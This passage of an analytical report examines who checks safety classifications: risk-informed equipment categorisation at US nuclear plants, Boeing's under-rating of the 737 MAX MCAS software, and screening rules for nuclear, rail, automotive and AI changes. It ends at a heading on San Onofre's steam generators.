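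Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year. It would be 9.97 × 10⁻⁶ if a certain pump never failed and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ if the pump had failed. The pump's Fussell-Vesely importance is therefore 0.003 and its risk achievement worth is 1.5. Both are below the cut-offs, so the pump is a candidate for low significance.

The two measures identify different components. If *p* is the probability that a component fails when needed, and *W* is its risk achievement worth, its Fussell-Vesely importance is roughly *p* × (*W* − 1) when *p* is small. If a component fails once in 100,000 demands and its failure multiplies the risk by 100, its Fussell-Vesely importance is only about 0.001, but its risk achievement worth would keep it in the stricter class.

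A plant usually has several similar components, and one cause, such as a maintenance error, can disable them together. The guide has a separate cut-off of 20 for the risk achievement worth of these common-cause failures. In its worked example, a valve has six failure modes, each with a Fussell-Vesely importance below 0.005, but their sum is about 0.011. The joint failure of this valve and two others would multiply the risk by 54. Either result makes the valve safety-significant, although its failure alone has a risk achievement worth of only 1.7.

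The measures depend on how reliable the component is now. The numbers for the pump imply it fails about 0.6 percent of the time. If lighter maintenance raised that to 1 percent, its Fussell-Vesely importance would pass 0.005, and the pump would no longer qualify for the downgrade that allowed the lighter maintenance. This is the circularity described earlier for pipes. Risk achievement worth would barely change, because it already assumes the pump has failed.

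The fourth step partly guards against this. The guide suggests multiplying the failure probabilities of all the low-significance components by 3 to 5. Tripling the pump's failure probability would raise core damage frequency by only 0.6 percent, but doing the same for a hundred such components would raise it by about 60 percent, even without counting accidents in which several fail together. If the total increase exceeds the regulator's guidelines, the plant may have to lower the Fussell-Vesely cut-off, for example to 0.0025, which would make the pump, at 0.003, safety-significant.

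### Failures that the model leaves out

If a failure is missing from the model, analysts calculate *F*, *F*₀ and *F*₁ without it. A component that does not appear in the model at all has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0 and a risk achievement worth of 1, the same values as a component that truly has no effect on safety.

The model can also include a component but omit one of its failure modes. Suppose nobody listed a second way the pump can fail, and that failure adds 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the real core damage frequency. The pump's true Fussell-Vesely importance is then about 0.023, more than four times the cut-off, but the model still gives 0.003. Multiplying the modelled failure probabilities doesn't help, because the model has no probability for the missing failure.

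The panel is supposed to look beyond the model. For safety-related equipment with a low provisional class, the guide asks members to consider, among other things, whether:

- a failure could start an accident that the analysts had left out as too rare;
- a failure could disable a basic safety function indirectly, for instance because a room loses its cooling;
- the emergency procedures rely on the item as the only way to carry out a necessary action;
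- the plant could still reach and maintain a safe shutdown without it.

An operator may know that the crew depends on a particular gauge in an emergency even though the risk model doesn't include it. The third question would then keep the gauge in the stricter class.

That question covers only equipment that is the sole means of doing something. If either of two instruments would do, neither is the sole means, so both could be given a low class. The engineers partly cover this gap in their earlier defence-in-depth check, where they assume that identical low-class items in the same system all fail together. Both checks could still miss two different instruments in different systems. The panel also has to think of the relevant failure, and the hospital teams' omissions suggest that including several disciplines doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

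### What the panel may change

The guide recommends at least five panel members who together cover the disciplines the rule requires, from risk assessment to plant operation. They come from the plant's own staff, with outside consultants if needed, and one person may be an expert in more than one field. Members try to reach consensus and record disagreements, but a simple majority is enough for a final decision.

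The panel has much more freedom to raise a class than to lower one:

| Result before the panel meets | What the panel may do |
|---|---|
| Significant in the model of accidents that start inside the plant | Cannot lower it |
| Significant in a screening analysis or in the defence-in-depth check | Cannot lower it |
| Significant when the risks are combined | Cannot lower it |
| Significant only in a separate risk model for fire, earthquakes, other external hazards or shutdown | May lower it, with supporting reasons |
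| Significant only when analysts vary the model's assumptions | May lower it, with supporting reasons |
| Low in every assessment | May accept the low class or raise it |

The fourth row can matter a lot. Suppose a component has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.10 for earthquakes and none for other hazards, and earthquakes account for 1 percent of the plant's total core damage frequency. Its combined importance is 0.001, so the panel may rate it low. The industry justifies this by saying that models of external hazards tend to be more pessimistic than models of internal failures. That is reasonable if the earthquake estimate is too high, but if it is too low, the calculation makes an important component look unimportant.

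The panel can also send an item back if it decides that the engineers did not evaluate it properly, and the new evaluation may produce a lower class. Engineers need some way to correct mistakes, but sending items back is also a way to get around the ban on lowering a class directly.

The panel's members largely decide for themselves how closely to look. The guide's sample worksheet gives them a recommended class and the reasons for it, so they usually see the engineers' answer before forming their own. They do not have to check that the engineers matched each component to the right function. Normally someone tells them that the defence-in-depth criteria are met, and they reopen the question only if they see a reason to. By the standards of the previous sections, this review depends considerably on the original analysis.

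### What South Texas did

The South Texas Project plant tried this approach before the rule existed. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission exempted the plant's low-significance equipment from many special requirements. The request covered 15 of the 18 quality assurance criteria, all except design control, the handling of defective parts and corrective action (Federal Register, 2001).

South Texas used a working group to rank equipment and a separate expert panel to approve the results. According to the plant's slides in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Meeting on Risk-Categorization Process for Exemption from Special Treatment Requirements* (2000), members scored each system function from 0 to 5 on five questions, such as whether it helped to control an accident and whether the emergency procedures relied on it. They weighted the scores and added them up, for a maximum of 100. A total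 above 70 meant high significance, 41 to 70 medium, 21 to 40 low, and anything less not risk-significant.

Adding scores can hide one serious answer among several mild ones. A function that scored 4 for accident control and 0 on everything else would total 20 and fall into the lowest rank. South Texas therefore let some answers determine the rank on their own. For example, a score of 5 for emergency procedures automatically placed a function in the high rank.

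Each component began with the highest rank of any function it supported, and the working group then adjusted it. By April 2000 the group had ranked 22,380 components in each of the two reactor units. It left 15,010 at their starting rank, raised 85 and lowered 7,285. More reductions than increases are to be expected, because starting from the highest rank leaves little room to go up, and a component can matter less than the function it supports. For example, a drain valve on an important cooling line may not affect the flow if it fails.

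Many of the 7,285 reductions came from general rules for types of component, including drain valves, indicators and valves locked open. A mistake in one of these rules would affect every component it covered. One rule usually put a control-room switch one rank below the equipment it operated. The regulator's staff questioned this, because operators might need such a switch to start a protective system by hand. South Texas answered that the systems normally start automatically and that operators have other switches. It kept some cooling-system switches at the higher rank.

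The slides also show that the group's ranking matched the risk model's for 83 percent of the components that had both. The group ranked 10 percent higher than the model did and 7 percent lower, and South Texas kept the higher rank whenever the two differed. This is fairly good evidence that the group could add caution to the model's rankings, but weaker evidence that either ranking was correct, because a risk analyst sat in the group and briefed it on the model's assumptions.

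Most components had no result from the model to compare. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside technical advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supported the exemption in *South Texas Project Nuclear Operating Company Requests for Exemption* (2001). It noted that South Texas had used importance measures for only about 2,400 of the roughly 44,000 components in the two units. The expert panel had classified the rest, about 94 percent, so it was the main classifier and the model checked only a small minority of its decisions.

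South Texas also used the process to identify 372 non-safety-related items that mattered to risk, and promised to upgrade them to safety-related as far as possible. It reviewed its rankings every six months. In the first two reviews, it reported raising the ranking of a pressure switch on a steam relief valve from low to medium because the switch had been unreliable.

### What the regulator's reviewers found

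While reviewing the South Texas request, the regulator's staff found that the method's importance measures covered core damage and large early releases, but not a containment that fails many hours into an accident. In draft answers included in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Transmittal of Meeting Handout Materials for Immediate Placement in the Public Domain* (2001), South Texas calculated that seven circuit breakers it had ranked medium would rank high for late containment failure. It argued that this made no practical difference because the breakers' systems had not yet gone through the full process, which would have raised the breakers' rank to match equivalent breakers elsewhere in the plant. It also said it was seeking exemptions only for its two lowest ranks.

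The case shows why someone outside the plant should examine the method even when the immediate effect is small. In a letter to the industry, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked that panels explicitly consider long-term containment integrity. The 2005 guide includes it in both the defence-in-depth check and the panel's questions.

The staff also thought the method too weak to justify dropping inspections of pipes and other pressure-holding parts. South Texas compared its rankings with those from another method, which the regulator had already approved for pipe inspections. Everything the plant had ranked low was also low under the other method, except some piping in the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails. The other method ranked that piping medium. South Texas proposed using the stricter of the two rankings for its more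 important piping and a shorter version of the other method for the rest.

In 1999, the Advisory Committee said that expert panels needed guidance and training, according to a transcript published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It later recommended making the panels' criteria explicit, according to another Commission transcript. The 2005 guide has a training list and written criteria, so the industry responded to both points.

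### How well does downgraded equipment perform?

Before the exemption, South Texas compared failure rates for safety-related and non-safety-related equipment across the US industry, using records of more than 670,000 components and 166,000 failures. In a group that included circuit breakers and hand switches, the safety-related items failed 8.4 times per ten million hours and the others 7.6 times. South Texas concluded that special treatment did not make such equipment noticeably more reliable.

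This data set is large, but comparing the two groups can't show what would happen to the same equipment after a downgrade. The Advisory Committee pointed out that the failures occurred in normal operation, while special treatment is largely meant for abnormal conditions. A motor that runs well for 20 years in a dry room may still fail in hot steam. The two groups may also have done different jobs and had different tests.

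The Committee also noted that no model could estimate how special treatment affects the chance of failure. South Texas multiplied the failure rates of its downgraded components by 10 and found that the plant's risk was still acceptable. When an earlier draft of the industry guide proposed a factor of 5, the Committee called the justification weak. Under the final guide, plants choose an increase in failure rates that their monitoring could detect.

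That is practical for common equipment. Suppose a plant has 100 similar valves, each with a 0.6 percent chance of failing a test, and tests each one four times a year. On average, 2.4 tests would fail each year, or about 7 if the failure rate tripled, so staff should soon notice the change. With only five valves, the average would be one failure every eight years, or one every three years if the rate tripled. Staff could easily attribute that increase to bad luck. Neither calculation covers failures that occur only in an earthquake or a severe accident.

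Plants must change the class or treatment of RISC-3 equipment if its failure rate gets too close to what the calculations assumed, but the exemption from event reporting makes this hard for outsiders to check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved Vogtle in Georgia as the rule's pilot plant in December 2014, ten years after issuing the rule, and approved the D.C. Cook plant in 2025. None of the documents cited here gives before-and-after failure rates for downgraded equipment at these plants or at South Texas, or the number of items that Vogtle's panel reclassified.

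### Is a panel of plant staff enough?

The panel is cross-functional but has no managerial, financial or organisational independence from the plant. Its members work for the company that saves money when equipment moves to RISC-3. The engineers and the panel normally answer to the same company, although the Nuclear Energy Institute describes them as two different plant organisations with their own perspectives.

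Supporters can argue that the independent review comes earlier, when the regulator examines the method and the quality of the risk model. Reviewers from outside the plant must also check the risk model against a standard that the regulator accepts. The panel then applies rules that mostly prevent it from lowering a class, which limits the harm a member could do by trying to please management. Plant staff also know the equipment best. If a regulator spent ten minutes on each component that South Texas ranked in one unit, it would need about 3,700 hours, and its reviewers would still need the plant's operators to explain how the equipment works in practice.

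The main weakness in this argument is that the restrictions apply only after someone has found an item significant. At South Texas the model gave no importance measure for most components, so plant employees classified them by judgement. A majority could outvote the only member who knew of a problem, and the regulator would not have to approve the resulting class.

Plants also have a stronger incentive to look for downgrades than for upgrades. Under the guide, a plant can do extra engineering work to see whether some components that support an important function could move to a lower class, and it decides whether to do so based on the expected benefit. The panel must review any such downgrade, but nobody has the same financial reason to re-examine components already rated low.

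Before the rule, the regulator and the industry discussed whether trials could determine how much outside review was needed. Meeting notes published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission record a suggestion that panels would need less regulatory review if they were reasonably consistent and predictable. Consistency would be useful, but panels with the same training and similar models could consistently miss the same failures.

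Approving the method can replace checking the results only to the extent that errors come from the method. A flaw in the method, such as ignoring late containment failure, affects many components, and a regulator may need to find it only once. But reviewing the method will not reveal that an engineer matched one valve to the wrong function.

Regulators could look for this second kind of error by having independent reviewers classify a random sample of RISC-3 items without seeing the panel's reasons. If the reviewers agreed with the panel on all 60 items in a sample, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the plant's RISC-3 items were misclassified. To show with the same confidence that the error rate was below one in 1,000, they would need to sample about 3,000 items. A small audit could therefore detect frequent errors but would probably miss a rare, serious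 one.

### Rules for new reactors and the 2026 proposals

Part 53 is a newer, optional set of regulations for licensing commercial nuclear plants of any technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission based the proposed version, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, largely on a method that utilities developed with support from the US Department of Energy. Designers use that method to select the accidents they must consider, classify equipment and assess defence in depth.

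Under the Commission's proposal, equipment gets its class during design, while most plants using 10 CFR 50.69 already have years of operating records. A new type of valve has no such records, so its class depends more on the risk model. The proposal's introduction gives risk assessment "a prominent role" but does not mention a panel like the one in the 2004 rule, which leaves open whether people from several disciplines must approve the classes.

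In 2026 the Commission responded to President Trump's May 2025 Executive Order 14300 with *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which proposed much broader changes. By then the Commission was treating Part 53 as an existing regulation. One proposal would give applicants an optional alternative to the current quality assurance criteria, with requirements graded by how much each item contributes to safety and risk. The Commission would also stop overseeing some suppliers where appropriate. Another proposal would let plants use numerical risk results to show that certain changes do not need prior approval.

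These proposals would give risk model results more weight, so leaving a failure out of a model would do more damage. The Commission estimates that the whole package would save the industry and the regulator $1.86 billion before discounting. The main provisions listed in the package's executive summary would not change 10 CFR 50.69 or its panel. The summary also does not specify who would assign the grades under the new quality assurance option.

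The newest method for the 2004 rule itself still uses the panel. In July 2025 the Commission's staff completed their review of this method, a simpler way to classify pipes and other pressure-holding parts. Ten of its twelve criteria use standard lists of equipment and configurations that always count as safety-significant, and only one uses the plant's own risk figures. The lists give plant staff less room for judgement about the most important parts. The panel then reviews the results and can still object to a low class for anything not on the lists.

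## Why was the 737 MAX's flight-control software not reclassified?

Staff at US nuclear plants assign safety classes using a method the regulator has approved. US aviation also relies on the industry's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check its designs on the FAA's behalf. Under this arrangement, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software in its 737 MAX too low a safety class and did not raise it after making the software more powerful. The software later pushed two aircraft into dives. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people aboard.

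Two investigations supply most of the evidence. Staff for the Democratic majority of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They obtained about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen interviews. The report is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, and it is more reliable when it quotes internal emails than when it infers motives. The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) from an outside chair and 28 specialists. The specialists came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and the FAA members had not worked on approving the MAX.

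### What MCAS did

The MAX is an update of an airliner that the FAA first approved in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres this arrangement tended to push the nose up, and the pilot's control column offered less resistance than the rules require. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

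MCAS read this angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors on each flight, alternating between them. If the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down unnecessarily, and could do so again after the pilot corrected it. This happened on both accident flights. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

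Boeing had already built a version of the software with more safeguards for a military refuelling tanker. It used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. The tanker's pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the control column.

### How Boeing rated its failure

On aviation's scale from minor to catastrophic, Boeing gave MCAS different classes for different failures and flight conditions.

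| Failure | Flight condition | Class |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS moves the stabiliser when it should not | Wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot keeps tightening a fast turn | Hazardous |
| MCAS moves the stabiliser when it should not | Ordinary flight | Major |
| MCAS does not work | No separate condition given | Minor |

The major rating comes from Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, which does not give the flight condition. The hazardous rating covered wind-up turns, so the major one presumably covered ordinary flight.

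Boeing met the limit for a hazardous failure, about one in ten million flight hours, by multiplying the probability that MCAS would fail by the probability that the aircraft would be in the unusual part of its flight range where the failure was hazardous. Boeing took the second probability to be one in 1,000, so MCAS itself could fail up to once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned the use of the one in 1,000 figure because it came from guidance meant for choosing flight tests.

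No such allowance for rarity applies to ordinary flight, because an airliner spends nearly all its time in it. Major failures there are allowed about once in 100,000 hours, already a stricter limit than the one Boeing had derived for wind-up turns. A catastrophic rating for ordinary flight would have lowered the limit to once in a billion hours. It would also have ruled out the design, because no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure and MCAS depended on one sensor.

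### Four seconds

In its ratings, Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency in which the motor keeps moving the stabiliser by itself. Pilots learn to stop it by switching off the motor. Boeing expected them to respond within about four seconds.

The four-second figure followed FAA guidance for flight tests. A test pilot knows which fault is coming, so the guidance imposes a delay to imitate an ordinary pilot, often one second to recognise the fault and three more before acting. Manufacturers came to assume the same four seconds in their designs. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support this assumption and traced the three seconds back to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even with events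 they were expecting. The FAA's guidance required manufacturers to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

Boeing's tests had also given it reason for doubt. On 1 November 2012, an engineer emailed two test pilots about recent simulator sessions in which the stabiliser ran away during a wind-up turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, had responded in about four seconds. The other had taken more than ten, could not stop the aircraft from going too fast, and called the result catastrophic. The engineer asked whether to rate the failure as hazardous or "step up to catastrophic", on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise it quickly enough. According to Aviation Week, the faster pilot replied that the question needed more analysis.

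Boeing needed slow reactions to be extremely rare, and two pilots are far too few to show how often crews would be slow. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and a crew that reacts too slowly loses the aircraft. Such accidents would stay below one in a billion flight hours only if fewer than one crew in 10,000 reacted too slowly. Boeing would have needed about 30,000 simulator sessions without a slow reaction to show this with 95 percent confidence.

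The sessions were also easier than a real failure. On the Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor not only set off MCAS but also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and caused false readings of speed and altitude. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to MCAS with all these warnings at once. The board examined the two accident flights and an earlier flight of the Lion Air aircraft, which landed safely despite the same fault, and found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

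Boeing had therefore identified the right failure, an unwanted activation, but had tested it without the other effects of its most likely cause.

### From the question to the approval

In May 2013, with the engineer's question still open, Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. They warned in the minutes that emphasising it as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to call it MCAS inside the company and to present it to outsiders as an addition to the Speed Trim System, which older 737s already had. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA accepted the plan.

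By July 2015 Boeing had settled on a classification of "hazardous" for wind-up turns. In an internal document, it justified this by citing "teamwork" and pilots' training to recognise a runaway stabiliser, and recorded that a reaction time of more than ten seconds had been catastrophic. Boeing issued six versions of the document between 2015 and 2018, and the wording on this point hardly changed.

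In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly as it approached a stall at low speed. Boeing decided to use MCAS for this too. On 30 March the programme's leaders approved a version that could work at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 before.

This made the assumed reaction time much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so one activation of the original version reached its limit in about 2.2 seconds, and a pilot who reacted in ten seconds would have faced the same movement as one who reacted in four. One activation of the new version could last about nine seconds, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds would face about 1.1 degrees of movement, and one who took ten would face the full 2.5. The 2012 sessions had simulated a stabiliser that kept moving until the pilot stopped it, so the slow result was more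 relevant to the new version than to the old one.

A few hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the technical pilot did. Removing MCAS from the manual also weakened the case for the hazardous rating. In 2012 the engineer had asked whether pilots who were trained on MCAS, or knew about it, would respond fast enough, but most MAX pilots would now not know the system existed.

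Aviation Week reported that Boeing did not re-run its safety assessments for the new version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found only that Boeing had not "consistently updated" them. The preliminary safety assessment and the plans for demonstrating compliance did not describe the software's expansion to low speeds.

In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept working against his attempts to adjust the stabiliser. Engineers discussed the problem by email, and one asked what would happen if the angle sensor were faulty. A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was wrong. Another thought the repeated activation was not a safety matter, except that a pilot fighting it might leave the stabiliser badly out of position. On 22 June participants in a meeting considered a false high reading from the sensor and concluded that the effect of MCAS would be small compared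 with the other systems' reactions. They saw no need for a redesign for this reason or for more flight tests. The FAA approved the MAX on 8 March 2017.

### Who saw what

| Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers and test pilots | The slow reaction in 2012, the new limit and the repeated activation | Kept the rating and decided against a redesign |
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | At least four worked on or received documents recording the slow reaction | Apparently did not tell the FAA |
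| The MAX's chief project engineer | That MCAS existed and was changing, but not that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly | Approved it |
| The FAA's engineers | A summary of the hazard ratings and scattered descriptions of MCAS | Let Boeing approve the final safety assessments |
| The FAA official responsible for the manual | The original version of MCAS | Agreed to remove it from the manual |

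The Boeing employees acting for the FAA were in the best position to intervene, since they had access to the company's internal documents and a duty to the regulator. In December 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 the same engineer raised the issue of MCAS activating repeatedly and recommended looking into it further. But no rule specifically required these employees to pass such concerns to the FAA, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of them did.

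The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee that he had not known about the slow simulator reaction either. Engineers on the programme reported to the heads of their own disciplines, not to him. This gave them some managerial independence from the programme, but it also meant that Teal, who approved MCAS, depended on others to tell him what mattered.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had originally intended to keep approval of the two safety assessments most relevant to MCAS, but it delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, just after rejecting a draft that needed corrections.

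### Four explanations

Missing information explains the FAA's failure better than it explains Boeing's. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, while the details and assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that this material arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design. Boeing had the simulator result, the new limit and the sensor design in its records, although some of its engineers were mistaken about what a faulty sensor would do.

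People who had part of this information did not put it together because the review was fragmented. The documents Boeing submitted were mostly revisions of those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. FAA rules for updated aircraft also focus on the parts that change and the parts affected by the change. The angle sensors had not changed and were counted as unaffected, although a false reading from one of them now had far more serious consequences because of MCAS. The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 "issue papers" on subjects that needed special attention during the approval, but none on MCAS.

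The reviewers' independence was also weak. The Boeing employees acting for the FAA depended on the company financially, and the Joint Authorities team found signs of undue pressure on them. Under company procedures, they had to try to resolve a problem inside Boeing before taking it to FAA engineers. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The team thought the FAA had known too little about MCAS to oversee it, but did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use.

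Cost and schedule pressure is well documented, but its effect on MCAS's hazard class is less clear. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. In May 2013 Teal listed a possible increase in training, partly because of MCAS, among the programme's open risks. That month, someone complained in Boeing's tracking system that every new "buzzword" cost the company and its customers money through changes to manuals and training. These records show why Boeing played down the novelty of MCAS in its name and description, but they do not show anyone choosing a lower hazard class to save money. The pressure may have affected the class indirectly, because a system that looked familiar attracted less scrutiny.

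Of the four factors, fragmented review and weak independence seem to have mattered most inside Boeing. Employees had asked nearly all the right questions, but colleagues had answered them without checking their answers against a realistic test.

### What Boeing and the FAA said

Boeing denied hiding MCAS. Its lawyer told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in September 2020 that employees had repeatedly disclosed the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. Boeing also said it had told regulators that it had expanded MCAS to operate at low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight tests.

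The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that parts of the FAA knew about MCAS, but found that FAA engineers could not have learned from the certification documents which signals the software used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of Speed Trim that would rarely activate, so the FAA did not focus on it.

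Boeing defended the rating, saying that its experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and repeated activation and had concluded that a crew could manage with well-understood techniques. Teal maintained that the aircraft had been certified as safe through the proper process. Aviation Week pointed out that the four-second assumption followed accepted FAA standards, and the FAA's draft review after the first crash found no breach of the regulations.

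The FAA said it had acted immediately after the Lion Air crash by ordering airlines to remind crews of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That order did not mention MCAS, and it still relied on the same procedure and expectations of pilots. Boeing and the FAA had decided by then that the software needed changing, but that the risk did not justify further action in the meantime. The second crash came about four months after the order.

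### Would a compulsory review have raised the class?

Requiring Boeing to hold a cross-functional review of every change to MCAS would probably not have been enough. The meeting of 22 June 2016 was close to such a review, since Boeing described its participants as technical experts and pilots. They discussed the failure that later caused both crashes and decided that the design could stay as it was.

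A review would have had a much better chance if Boeing had given it the right material:

- the 2012 simulator results, including the slow reaction;
- the new 2.5-degree limit and the possibility of repeated activation;
- a list of everything else that happens in the cockpit when an angle sensor fails;
- new simulator sessions with ordinary airline crews who had not been told about MCAS.

Boeing already had the first two items and could have produced the others at modest cost. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations without correction from the pilot. A panel that had seen this could hardly have kept the major rating for ordinary flight, and would next have had to decide whether to rely on crews to prevent a catastrophe. A catastrophic rating would have made a second sensor or some other protection almost unavoidable.

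The Joint Authorities Technical Review also believed that the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer design. MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, to change how the control column felt. The reviewers thought an issue paper on this would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the smaller tail surface that pilots move with the column. They recommended compulsory reviews of the whole aircraft, including its crew. These are expert judgements made after two crashes had shown where the problem was. The FAA's engineers in 2016 would have had to find it among thousands of pages on the whole aircraft.

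Managers can also overrule independent specialists who identify a problem. During the same certification, FAA engineers objected that fragments from an exploding engine could cut the cable controlling the MAX's rudder. At least six specialists refused to accept the proposed method of showing compliance. An expert panel and then a safety oversight board agreed with them, but FAA managers decided that the rules had been followed and approved the design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended otherwise. It accepted that managers may overrule their experts, but objected that the managers had not persuasively answered the experts' concerns. Managers could also have overruled a compulsory review of MCAS if its findings had been only advisory.

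### Reforms since the crashes

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Manufacturers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that changes an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and explain how it can fail. This duty applies whatever class the manufacturer gave the system, so it would have covered MCAS even with a low rating. Manufacturers must also disclose any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic.

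If a feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the Act also requires the FAA to check the assumptions about human behaviour before it lets a manufacturer's employees approve the safety assessment. For MCAS, the FAA would have had to check the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. This protection depends on somebody recognising how serious the failure could be. MCAS's hazardous rating for wind-up turns should have been enough to require the check, but a system rated only major might not be checked.

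In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments. The Joint Authorities reviewers had urged the agency to speed up this update, which an advisory group had recommended in 2001. The rule makes the standards for assessments more consistent and is stricter about hidden faults that become dangerous when a second fault occurs. It does less to address the main weakness in the MCAS assessment, an untested assumption about pilots.

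In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with employees acting for the FAA, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years, and in September it again let the company issue some of the final airworthiness certificates for newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Those certificates confirm that each aircraft matches the approved design, so Boeing's record in issuing them is not evidence of whether it now classifies new software correctly.

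## Who checks a decision that no independent review is needed?

An aircraft manufacturer that rates a failure as only major may avoid the FAA's check of its assumptions about pilots, and that check might have shown the rating was too low. Many safety rules similarly start with a screening decision about whether a change or system needs full or independent review, and the person who makes it usually works for the company that would have to pay for the review.

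A mistaken decision that no independent review is needed can stand for years, because it keeps away the people most likely to notice the mistake. When a review is unnecessary, reviewers tend to notice because they find little to worry about.

Wrong "no" decisions are also hard to find among the correct ones. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year, of which 60 need independent review. Its staff send 45 of the 60 to a reviewer and let the other 15 through. Only 15 of the 955 "no" decisions are wrong, or 1.6 percent, so an auditor who looked through the files would think the staff were deciding well, even though a quarter of the changes that needed a review did not get one.

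The table compares four rules by who makes the screening decision, on what criteria, and who sees a "no".

| Rule | Who decides | Criteria | Who sees a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.59 | The plant | Whether the change alters the licence's operating limits or meets any of eight criteria | Inspectors, for a sample every three years |
| EU railways, Regulation 402/2013 | The company making the change | Expert judgement on six criteria | The national safety authority, in a yearly summary or an audit |
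| Cars, ISO 26262 | The carmaker's hazard analysis team | Severity, exposure and controllability | Apparently an independent reviewer, every time |
| EU AI Act, Article 6, as adopted in 2024 | The system's provider | Whether the system does only a limited task and poses no significant risk | Anyone, in a public register; authorities can ask for the reasons |

### Changing a nuclear plant without asking

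A US nuclear plant's licence rests on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the calculations that show it is safe. The plant may change equipment or procedures in that report without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under the rule set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. It needs a licence amendment first if the change alters the technical specifications (the operating limits written into the licence) or would do any of the following:

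- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, or in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of either;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from a method of calculation described in the report.

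Without the last criterion, a plant might make a worse design pass by switching to a more lenient method of calculation. The rule lets a plant adjust part of a method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and switch to another method only if the Commission has approved that method for the intended application.

To apply the rule, plant staff first screen the change to see whether it affects anything the criteria protect. If it does, they write a full evaluation against the criteria to determine whether the plant must apply for an amendment. An amendment requires a review by the Commission's staff, a public notice and a chance for the public to request a hearing.

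Each reactor unit produces about 475 screenings a year but only about five evaluations, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of the Inspector General (2014), in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process*. About 99 percent of screened changes therefore stop at screening. At least every two years, the plant must send the Commission a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation, but changes that stopped at screening have no evaluation to summarise.

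### San Onofre's new steam generators

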